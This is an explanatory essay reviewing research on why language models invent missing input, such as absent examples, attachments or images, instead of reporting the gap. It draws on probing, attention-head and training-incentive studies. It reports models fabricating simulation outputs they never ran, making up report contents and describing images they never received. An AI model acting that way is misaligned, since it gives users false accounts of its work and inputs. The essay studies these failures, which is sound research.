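*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traces the two abilities to different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, disabling the 3% of heads most involved in recognition reduced the share of answers that were among the permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the heads most involved in learning reduced that share by only about 10%, but cut accuracy by about 30%.

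The researchers then recorded the output of the recognition heads on prompts with examples and added it to the model's internal state on prompts without examples. Accuracy recovered to roughly the level reached with real examples. A model can evidently behave as if it had seen examples when its context contains none, although the recorded signal here came from real examples.

An instruction can have a similar effect without examples at any stage. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) recorded the activity of 20 attention heads while models followed short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding this activity to prompts that contained only the question raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

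They also compared these heads with the 20 that mattered most when models learned from examples. The two sets shared only seven heads in a 3-billion-weight Llama model and four in an 8-billion-weight one. If an instruction worked by making the model reconstruct examples internally, one would expect much more overlap. The model may also not form the task information until it uses it. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that transferable versions of this information tend to appear only at key tokens, such as the colon before an answer. No one has run these tests on the null-shot phrase, but the existing results make it unlikely that a model silently composes a set of examples before it answers.

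### How closely models follow the formula

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) challenges the Bayesian account. Liu gave six models, with up to 8 billion weights and no instruction tuning, eight examples all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. At most 12% of their answers were right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In another test, where the labels were a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog".

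Liu argues that a Bayesian learner should treat varied nonsense as uninformative and fall back on the sensible answer. Liu seems to overlook that eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the ninth will be nonsense too. Still, the results qualify Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm, which holds as long as the examples still show all the real labels.

Two studies from late 2026 compared models with exact Bayesian calculations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models every probability they needed and had them identify one of eight fictional protein classes from a series of experiments. The models' stated beliefs were almost exact with reasoning, but without it they strayed far from the correct ones after only a few experiments. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) found a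 similar difference when models had to combine a description of a task with a few examples. Without reasoning, every model made far too little use of a precise description, while four of the six came close to the ideal with reasoning on.

These tests required explicit arithmetic, so a model could fail them and still weigh evidence sensibly when predicting ordinary text. But they show that the formula is an ideal that a given model may fall far short of.

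Filbry and colleagues also found a clear case of fabrication on a harder version of the protein problem, which required a computer simulation. Reasoning models without access to code identified this requirement, and some then reported the output of simulations they had never run. The invented output was the kind of result that belonged at that point in the solution. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had a tool for running code, it ran the simulation and its answers nearly matched the exact ones.

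Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how far a guess about a task can go without examples to check it against. In their model a task consists of d unknown numbers. Each has variance τ₀² at first and τ² after a relevant description, and p is the probability that the description is about the right task. The expected error of the best possible prediction is then

[(1 − p²)τ₀² + p²τ²] × d

A more specific description reduces τ² but doesn't change the first term. When p is 0.9, at least 19% of the original error remains, however specific the description is. In the paper's illustration, a very specific description that is certainly relevant is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that it belongs to another task, it is worth fewer than five, because nothing in the prompt shows whether it applies. A model's guess about missing examples has the same weakness, since extra detail makes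 the guess more specific but no more likely to be right.

### Asking a model to write its own examples

In the ideal calculation, writing out an imaginary example adds no information. It can still help a real model, because knowledge in the weights may be more useful once it is in the text. *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners* (Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests this explicitly with "analogical prompting", which asks the model to recall a few relevant problems, explain how to solve each one and then solve the problem it was given.

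In one problem, an airline distributes three steak and three fish meals at random among a crew of six, and the task is to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 Turbo first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, then correctly answered 1/5. The table compares the prompt's accuracy with that of other prompts.

| Model and test | Question only | "Step by step" | Five real examples | Self-written examples |
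|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 75.0% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MATH | 33.0% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 37.3% |
| PaLM 2, GSM8K | 60.8% | 78.2% | 80.7% | 81.7% |
| PaLM 2, MATH | 27.1% | 29.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Self-written examples did best in every row, but beat the step-by-step prompt by at most five points. On competitive programming problems, GPT-4's first-attempt score rose only from 16% to 17%, or to 19% when it also wrote a short tutorial. Real examples are correct, but the model's own can match the problem more closely. The older text-davinci-003 scored 61% on GSM8K with its own examples and 57% with similar problems retrieved from a database. The weaker text-davinci-001 did slightly better with retrieved problems, scoring 11% against 9% with its own examples.

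It is less clear that the quality of the examples helps. Yasunaga and colleagues checked 50 correct solutions and 50 incorrect ones by hand. The recalled examples were relevant and correct in 35 of the correct solutions and 28 of the incorrect ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Eight of the incorrect solutions went wrong because the model followed its own examples too closely.

The researchers also tried generating the examples separately and then giving them to the model in a new prompt. This worked about as well, so accuracy seems to depend little on whether the examples are in the prompt or the model writes them while answering. The stated source of the examples matters a great deal to the user, though. A problem about marbles is a useful aid when the model presents it as recalled, but attributing it to the user's "Examples" section makes it a fabrication.

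### What recall cannot supply

A wrong guess does more harm when the answer depends more on the missing material. An algebra problem has the same solution whatever examples come before it, so P(y | x, e) ideally favours the same answer for every e. This is why a model can invent an "Examples" section and still get the algebra right. For the restaurant review, the answer depended on which of three schemes the user had in mind, and the most common scheme gave a reasonable guess.

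A summary of the attached report on remote work is much harder to guess, because each possible report needs a different summary. There are an enormous number of possible reports, so the model gives almost no probability to the user's own. It can produce plausible details, such as a survey of 1,200 employees at 14 firms, but it can't get closer to the real contents unless the report is well known enough to have been in the training data. The details it treats as typical aren't always neutral either. When models describe medical scans they never received, the diagnoses they invent lean towards disease.

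Xie and colleagues found a related limit in models trained on their artificial language. When the prompts came from concepts absent from pretraining, the models failed even if the prompts included examples. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a less strict limit. Depending on how varied the training tasks are and how long training lasts, small models behave either as if only the tasks they have seen exist or as if any task of the same general kind is possible. Models of the second kind can handle an unfamiliar task, but they need examples in the context to identify it. A model that knows more about workplace research would invent a more convincing report, but it would still have no way of knowing the user's figures.

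## Why the model does not notice or report the gap

A model that invents missing input instead of flagging it fails in one of two ways. In a detection failure, nothing inside the model distinguishes a prompt that includes the report it refers to from one that doesn't. In a reporting failure, something inside the model does distinguish them, but the model writes an answer anyway. Both failures can give the user the same invented content, such as a survey of 1,200 employees that doesn't exist.

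To tell whether a model fails to notice a gap or notices it but doesn't report it, researchers look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the prompt to the next token. If a simple classifier, called a probe, can work out from the activations that something is missing, then the activations contain that information. The information still may not affect the answer, so researchers also change the activations and see if the answer changes.

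### Finding what someone removed

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. In one version, the user is a student reciting a poem from memory, and the model has to list the lines the student left out. The prompt warns that lines may be missing and asks only for those lines, so the most natural explanation for a wrong answer is that the model failed to detect what was missing.

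The 4,302 test items are poems, number sequences and proposed code changes from the website GitHub. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the listed lines that really were missing) with recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole poem would have perfect recall but a precision of only about 10%, for an F1 of about 18%.

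| Model | Average | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2% | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6% | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 73.5% | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% |

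These are poor results for a task that a short program could do perfectly, and on the poems Mixtral did worse than if it had copied everything. Models are much better at spotting additions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code changes.

The researchers suggest that models miss removed lines because of how attention works. When a model processes a token, each attention head compares a "query" from that token with a "key" from every earlier token, and copies information mainly from those that match best. Unlike an inserted line, a removed line leaves no keys in the copy to match. To test this, the researchers marked every gap with the words "missing line". Average scores rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2%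 to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick.

The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker also makes the task easier, because the model can find the line before the marker in the original and copy the line that follows it there. The researchers didn't examine the attention heads.

Newer scores suggest that attention is less of an obstacle than it seemed. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which tests a standard format for describing benchmarks, includes a rerun of most of AbsenceBench with Claude Sonnet 4. The model scored 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers. It scored only 44.7% on code changes because it listed about 13 lines per item when fewer than four were missing, though its recall was 99.9%. These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because a first run went badly and the researchers then reran the test in smaller batches, repeating any batches that failed. The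 benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still lists only the original 14 models.

AbsenceBench also gives the model the complete original, which users with missing input can't do. A model summarising the manual that lost its pressure limit has no second copy to compare it with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with models that check AI-written clinical notes. When a note omits something, the checker has no text to cite, as it would for a wrong dose. A panel reviewing the suspected errors confirmed 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and 6.1% of the suspected omissions. Markers can't help here, since anyone able to place them would already know what was missing.

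A missing attachment differs from both cases. The words "the attached report" are in the prompt and have their own attention keys, and the model only needs to detect that no report accompanies them. AbsenceBench doesn't test this, so poor scores on it are weak evidence that models can't detect a missing attachment.

### When a name seems familiar

Chat models often decline to answer questions about people who don't exist, and researchers have traced part of the mechanism. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong.

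They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active almost only on known names, such as LeBron James. Another was active on unknown names, such as the made-up player Wilson Brown, and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

Both features affect whether the model declines to answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-weight chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and erasing it from the weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

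The same model also shows an almost pure reporting failure. Its activations separate known names from unknown ones, but when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it still leaned towards "yes".

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs, which map how features strengthen or weaken one another on a single prompt, to trace how such features influence an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude replied that it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. The graph contained a group of "can't answer" features that appear to be active by default, because features present in any conversation with a user activate them. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and Claude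 answered "Basketball".

Chat training seems to have created this default. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

To test the suppression step, the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, which made Claude name an apparently random sport. Inhibiting the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The graph therefore captures only part of the mechanism.

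When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he didn't write, without any intervention on the model. The features that respond to known names were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though Claude couldn't recall a correct answer.

The request about remote work might go wrong in the same way. Remote work is a familiar topic, so features for known topics could suppress "can't answer" even though the report is missing. This is an inference, because both studies examined facts recalled from memory, not prompts that refer to missing material. If it is right, models should fabricate more readily when the missing report is about a familiar topic than an obscure one, which would be easy to check.

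### Passages that don't contain the answer

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, come closer to missing input. They gave Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) a passage and a question, and in half of the cases the passage didn't contain the answer. They recorded the activations just before the model began its response and calculated the difference between two averages:

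v = mean(h | unanswerable) − mean(h | answerable)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and one token position, and v is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers scored a new prompt by how far its activations extend along v, and classed it as unanswerable if the score passed a threshold.

The score identified 83.6% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 81.9% for Gemma. The models declined fewer of them, even when prompted to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate. On some questions, then, the model answered and failed to report a gap that was detectable from its activations.

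The direction also worked on question sets it didn't come from. On unfamiliar sets it found 7.4% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average, while a conventional trained classifier found 30.2% fewer.

Adding the direction to the activations made the models abstain in about 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lavi and colleagues chose the direction from many candidates for how well it produced the word "unanswerable". The same direction also sorts the questions well, which is more informative. But every prompt contained a passage, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction would respond to a missing one.

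Strengthening a signal of this kind has less effect on wrong answers the model is confident in. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), researchers tested this in three open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Abstention rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on errors the models were unsure of, but by only 5, 4 and 2 points on confident errors. The researchers think the intervention only changes answers that were nearly tied. Their probe also flagged confident errors much less often, so these look more like failures to notice the problem than failures to report it, and a single model can evidently fail in both ways.

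A signal that marks one kind of unanswerable question may not mark another. *Dr. No* (2026) reports that, for questions about images, abstention features transfer unevenly between causes of unanswerability. This is another reason not to assume that findings about unknown names or inadequate passages also apply to missing attachments.

### Answers that don't depend on the image

A model that describes an image it never received may be doing the same thing as one that ignores an image it was given. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in two open models, Ovis2.5 (2 billion weights) and a Qwen3 vision model (32 billion).

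A response to a real image doesn't show whether the model used the image, so the researchers had each model answer every question with and without its image. They labelled the with-image response "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, without the image, wrote that it couldn't see one or couldn't answer. They left out responses that fitted neither description.

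Another model then reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. When one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, the two responses formed a contrastive pair, with the same image and almost the same question but different labels. A probe trained on these pairs is less able to rely on the question's topic or style.

All the probes in the next table are linear, meaning they add up the activations with fixed weights and compare the total with a threshold. The "difference" probe uses the activations with the image minus those without it. The text classifier uses only the words of the response. Guessing would give about 50%.

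| Accuracy, trained on contrastive pairs | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, linear probe | 75.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| Ovis, text classifier | 61.9% | 57.7% | 66.7% |
| Ovis, difference probe | 97.4% | 90.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, linear probe | 72.0% | 57.8% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, text classifier | 59.1% | 54.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen, difference probe | 96.0% | 79.4% | 76.2% |

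Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can detect mirage behaviour from the activations. More complex probes did little better on the pairs. The evidence is fairly good for the radiology questions, but elsewhere the linear probe sometimes beat the text classifier by only one to three points.

The difference probe's high accuracy is less informative than it seems. A mirage-like label means that the responses with and without the image were nearly the same, and the researchers recorded activations over those finished responses. Similar text produces similar activations, so the probe may largely be recovering the labeling rule.

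The researchers suggest that mirages come in two forms. In one, which they call a spurious image, the model builds up false visual content internally and answers as if it were looking at it. In the other, textual bias, it answers from the wording of the question and makes no use of visual information at all. They think the radiology questions mostly produce spurious images, because the text of these questions gives little away. To measure this, they compared the probability of the correct answer a after the question Q with its probability after an empty prompt Q₀, "What is the answer?":

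PHI = log p(a | Q) − log p(a | Q₀)

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, so the question alone made the correct answer more likely. On the radiology questions, the average was −0.41.

This supports the idea that textual bias plays a smaller part in radiology, but it isn't direct evidence of spurious images. A second model judged that 98% of the radiology questions with mirage-like responses needed their image, but the proportion was just as high for the other radiology questions. If mixing the two forms had been the problem, one might expect probes trained only on image-dependent questions from the other two benchmarks to be more accurate, but they weren't. Ben-Levi and colleagues call the distinction a hypothesis and the findings correlational. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that they never tried a wrong image, which would have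 shown more directly whether a response depended on the picture.

If the model forms a spurious image, it would fail to detect that the real one is missing, because its internal state would resemble one produced by a real picture. With textual bias, the model might detect that no image had arrived and still answer from the question. The probe results can't show which occurs, because the activations came from prompts that included the image.

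Some evidence suggests that models register when a particular thing is absent from an image they did receive. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies neurons that respond differently to words for things the image doesn't show. On questions whose correct answer was "no", suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 41.5%, while strengthening them raised it only to 50.5%, so the signal has a small effect.

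### When the prompt overrides what the model can see

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of a model answering against information it has, in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*. They tested three open models, each with about 7 billion weights, on images containing a known number of objects. They first asked the model how many objects there were and kept the images where it counted correctly. Then they asked it to describe the objects but overstated the number by one to five, for instance asking about four waterlilies in a picture of three.

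"The four waterlilies" implies that there is a fourth flower, much as "the attached report" implies that there is an attachment. When the image contained two to four objects, the models accepted the wrong number roughly 20% to 40% of the time. With more objects, this rose to 80% or 90%. Given a picture of nine cats, one model described fifty-nine. They had counted correctly just before, so a failure to see the objects doesn't fully explain the error, although the models were also less confident of the true count when there were more objects.

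To find the cause, the researchers disabled attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output with its average. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the prompt's number to the true one, then disabled the top three together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten together in each of the other models.

| Share of responses to the misleading prompt | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
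|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's number, unmodified model | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Prompt's number, random heads disabled | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Prompt's number, chosen heads disabled | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |
| True number, unmodified model | 45.7% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| True number, chosen heads disabled | 77.8% | 70.7% | 70.9% |

Disabling the chosen heads hardly changed accuracy on ordinary counting, except in LLaVA-OneVision, where it rose by about four points. When the prompt named a wrong colour, such as a purple banana, disabling the same heads cut the share of responses that repeated the false colour from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 79.7% to 20.3% in Qwen2-VL and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro.

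Many of these heads are in the first layers, and Rudman and colleagues conclude that they carry the prompt's claim forward before the model has fully combined text and image. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL share half of their ten most influential heads. Both use the same language model but process images differently, which suggests that the copying comes from the language model. If so, similar heads in a text-only model might copy a phrase like "the attached report" from the prompt into the answer, but the experiment never tested a prompt with a missing image.

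### What remains unknown about closed models

When a line is missing from a long document and no complete copy is available, the models tested probably fail mainly because they don't detect the gap. When a whole attachment is missing, they seem more likely to detect the gap and not report it, because open models can answer a question even when their activations indicate that it is unanswerable. But none of these studies recorded activations on a prompt that refers to a missing attachment.

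That experiment would be simple to run on an open model. It needs pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the report is included. A probe would be trained to distinguish the two versions using activations recorded before the response begins. If the probe also detected that the report was missing when the model went on to invent one, those cases would be reporting failures. Strengthening the activations along the probe's direction would then show whether the signal can change the answer.

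Outsiders can't do this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the leading closed models of 2026, because they can see only the outputs, not the activations. Anthropic could trace Claude 3.5 Haiku because it owns the model, but a small model from 2024 may be a poor guide to its successors. Outputs alone are ambiguous. When GPT-4 Turbo solved algebra problems without flagging the imaginary "Examples" section, it may not have detected the gap, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The same two explanations are possible when a model has a "not provided" option and doesn't use it.

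## How training rewards an answer over "nothing was attached"

If a model answers even though its activations indicate that something is missing, its training may explain why. Each stage could push the model towards answering. There is good evidence that the last stage does, which is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but little evidence for the first.

### Pretraining on text that lost its figures

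Much of the text used in pretraining originally came with other material, such as a chart or an attachment. A web page that discusses "the chart below" may enter the training data without the chart, and an email that begins "I attach the minutes" may enter it without the minutes. The writer could see the chart, so the text goes on to describe it. A model that learns to predict such text learns to describe charts that aren't in its context, because the text rarely contains a sentence like "there is no chart here".

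This is a conjecture, since nobody seems to have counted such passages or measured their effect. One could test it by training two small models on the same documents, with every reference to a lost figure removed for one of them, and comparing how often each model describes figures it never received.

A better-developed theory of pretraining errors comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and it doesn't depend on damaged text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare writing a valid response with the easier job of judging whether a given response is valid. Any language model can do the second job if one treats a response as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

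err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is its error rate when judging whether responses are valid, on a test set that is half valid responses and half random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, the gap between its probabilities and actual frequencies. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't judge unfamiliar ones, and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

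The contents of a missing report are as unpredictable as a stranger's birthday. But the theorem doesn't imply that a model must invent them, because "nothing was attached" is also a valid response. A calibrated model would give that response about the same probability as it has in similar training text, which is very low if people who write "the attached report" have nearly always attached one. Later training can change this, since a finished chat model doesn't have to be calibrated. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

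### Learning to comply

In instruction tuning, a request to summarise an article normally comes with the article, and the model learns to produce the summary. If few training requests are missing their material, the model has little chance to learn when to ask for it.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this matters. It collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, which fall into six groups, including false premises, unknown answers and subjective questions. The group closest to missing input is "underspecified context", where a question could be answered if more context were given. One example is "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", which omits the dog's weight.

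The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The researchers define abstention broadly enough to include pointing out that the weight is missing, so the measure covers much of what flagging means. Another model marks the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared the stages of training by testing Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Instruction tuning and then preference training made the model abstain more in most of the groups. But on underspecified context, abstention dropped sharply during instruction tuning and ended below the pretrained model's level. The researchers suggest that the tuning data contain few underspecified prompts, although they didn't retrain the model with more of them. The pretrained model's level is also somewhat unreliable, because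 a model that only continues text may write something that the marker counts as uncertainty without having detected that information is missing.

In preference training, people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to write the kind they prefer. A rater who doesn't check whether a file was attached may well prefer a fluent summary to a request for the file, and a reward model trained on such choices would score the summary higher too. The evidence for this is weak. Preference training made Tülu abstain more often in most groups, and it has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in other models' responses.

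The grading scheme of WildBench, a benchmark of real user conversations, gives some support to the suspicion. Models grade responses from 1 to 10. A response that doesn't meaningfully help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" response with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. As Kalai and colleagues point out, "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented content. A reply that no file came through might score just as low, unless the grader considers it helpful.

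### Why a guess beats an abstention

WildBench is unusual in giving any credit for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists through later training largely because most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an abstention. They developed the argument further in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

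Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being correct. Answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so even a wild guess is better than an abstention. To change this, a test could deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model scores best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

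With t = 0.75, an error loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model with 0.4 confidence would score 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 on average by answering, so it should abstain. The same guess would average 0.4 points under ordinary scoring. With 0.8 confidence, the model would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering, so it should answer.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, IFEval, includes a prompt that resembles a case of missing input. It asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words, without commas and with at least three highlighted sections. Responses are graded on whether they follow such instructions. A model that can't open web pages could pass by recalling or inventing a summary in that format, but would fail if it briefly replied that it can't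 open the page.

Two OpenAI models show how much the scoring matters. The researchers tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone. If each error lost 3 points, o4-mini would average −2.10 points a question and GPT-5-mini −0.46, and a model that never answered would beat both. GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have less knowledge than o4-mini. When both were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

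The same researchers then tried a simple way to reduce errors, having a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This lowered the accuracy of all four models they tested, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 71% to 61% and GPT-5 from 49% to 42%. When the prompt stated a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point per error, the method raised all four scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, even though it prevents many false answers.

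### Does the argument cover missing input?

Kalai and colleagues discuss facts that a model is unsure of. A missing attachment is different because the context shows that nothing is attached. "No report came through" is the correct answer, and a grader who knows that the report is missing should give it full marks. If that answer earns 1 point and an invented summary earns 0, the correct answer scores best even without a penalty for errors.

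The argument does apply when the grading doesn't account for the missing input, as with the script in the null-shot experiment. If an image failed to load in a test of image questions, a guess based on the wording of the question could earn a point, but "I can't see an image" could not.

The argument extends to a model that can't tell which kind of grader it faces. Let q be the probability that the grader rewards flagging, and p the probability that a guess is right when the grader expects an answer. Flagging scores q on average, and guessing scores (1 − q) × p. If p is 0.4, flagging scores higher only when q is above about 0.29. In training data where almost every request comes with its material, q is close to zero.

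A related limit, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that their definition of an error covers only what one can judge from the prompt and the response. If someone asks about phones but means landlines, an answer about mobile phones isn't an error by this definition. A made-up survey of 1,200 employees is an error, because the prompt contains no report. The manual that lost its pressure limit during conversion falls outside the definition, because nothing in the prompt shows that a limit ever existed.

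The most common complaint about rewarding abstention is that nobody would use a chatbot that keeps giving up. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter who made this complaint about OpenAI's less error-prone model, which would answer "I don't know" more than half the time. The worry is fair for obscure facts but has much less force for a missing file, because a user who learns that the upload failed can try again. Kalai and colleagues would let the prompt state how heavily errors are penalized, so that users could still request a guess, but they concede that real users rarely state a threshold for answering.

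It is also unclear how strongly benchmark scores shape a finished model, since developers don't necessarily train on these tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores still influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms, but don't measure that influence. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, so at least one developer will accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors.

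In *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, OpenAI argues that greater accuracy won't eliminate hallucination, because some questions are unanswerable however capable the model is. It also argues that hallucination is avoidable, because a model can always abstain. Both points apply when a report wasn't attached.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

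Reinforcement learning on mathematics directly adjusts a model's weights to raise its score. If every problem has an answer, responding that a problem lacks information never earns a reward.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. After training on solvable problems only, all four declined far fewer unanswerable questions than before. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward.

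The first figure in each cell is for training on solvable problems only, and the second is for training on the mixture. The first three rows show the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined, and the last two show accuracy on solvable ones.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% | 0% → 4% |
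| Declined, competition problems | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 1% |
| Declined, factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% | 16% → 35% |
| Correct, MATH-500 | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% | 70% → 70% |
| Correct, AMC 2023 | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% | 57% → 47% |

In one problem, somebody erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers removed the information about where the list starts. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37. The same model trained on the mixture worked out that the list's start and length were unknown, and replied "I don't know".

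This is the clearest evidence that reward on solvable problems causes the failure, because the researchers changed only the training problems. The effect carried over from mathematics to factual questions. However, the change hardly helped the smallest model, and accuracy on the AMC problems fell by 3 to 10 points, though there are only 40 of them. Another model wrote the unanswerable versions, and a manual check of a sample found about 13% of them faulty, so some of the lost accuracy may come from rewarding the models for declining problems they could have solved.

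The results for Tülu are consistent with this. Its last training stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and checkable instructions, lowered abstention after the earlier stages had mostly raised it. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average.

The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. For three of these datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question, which left a prompt much like a request about a document that was never attached. The reasoning models often made up the missing context and then solved the resulting problem. When one of them, s1.1, was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on solvable problems, but it abstained about as often as before on one dataset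 and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

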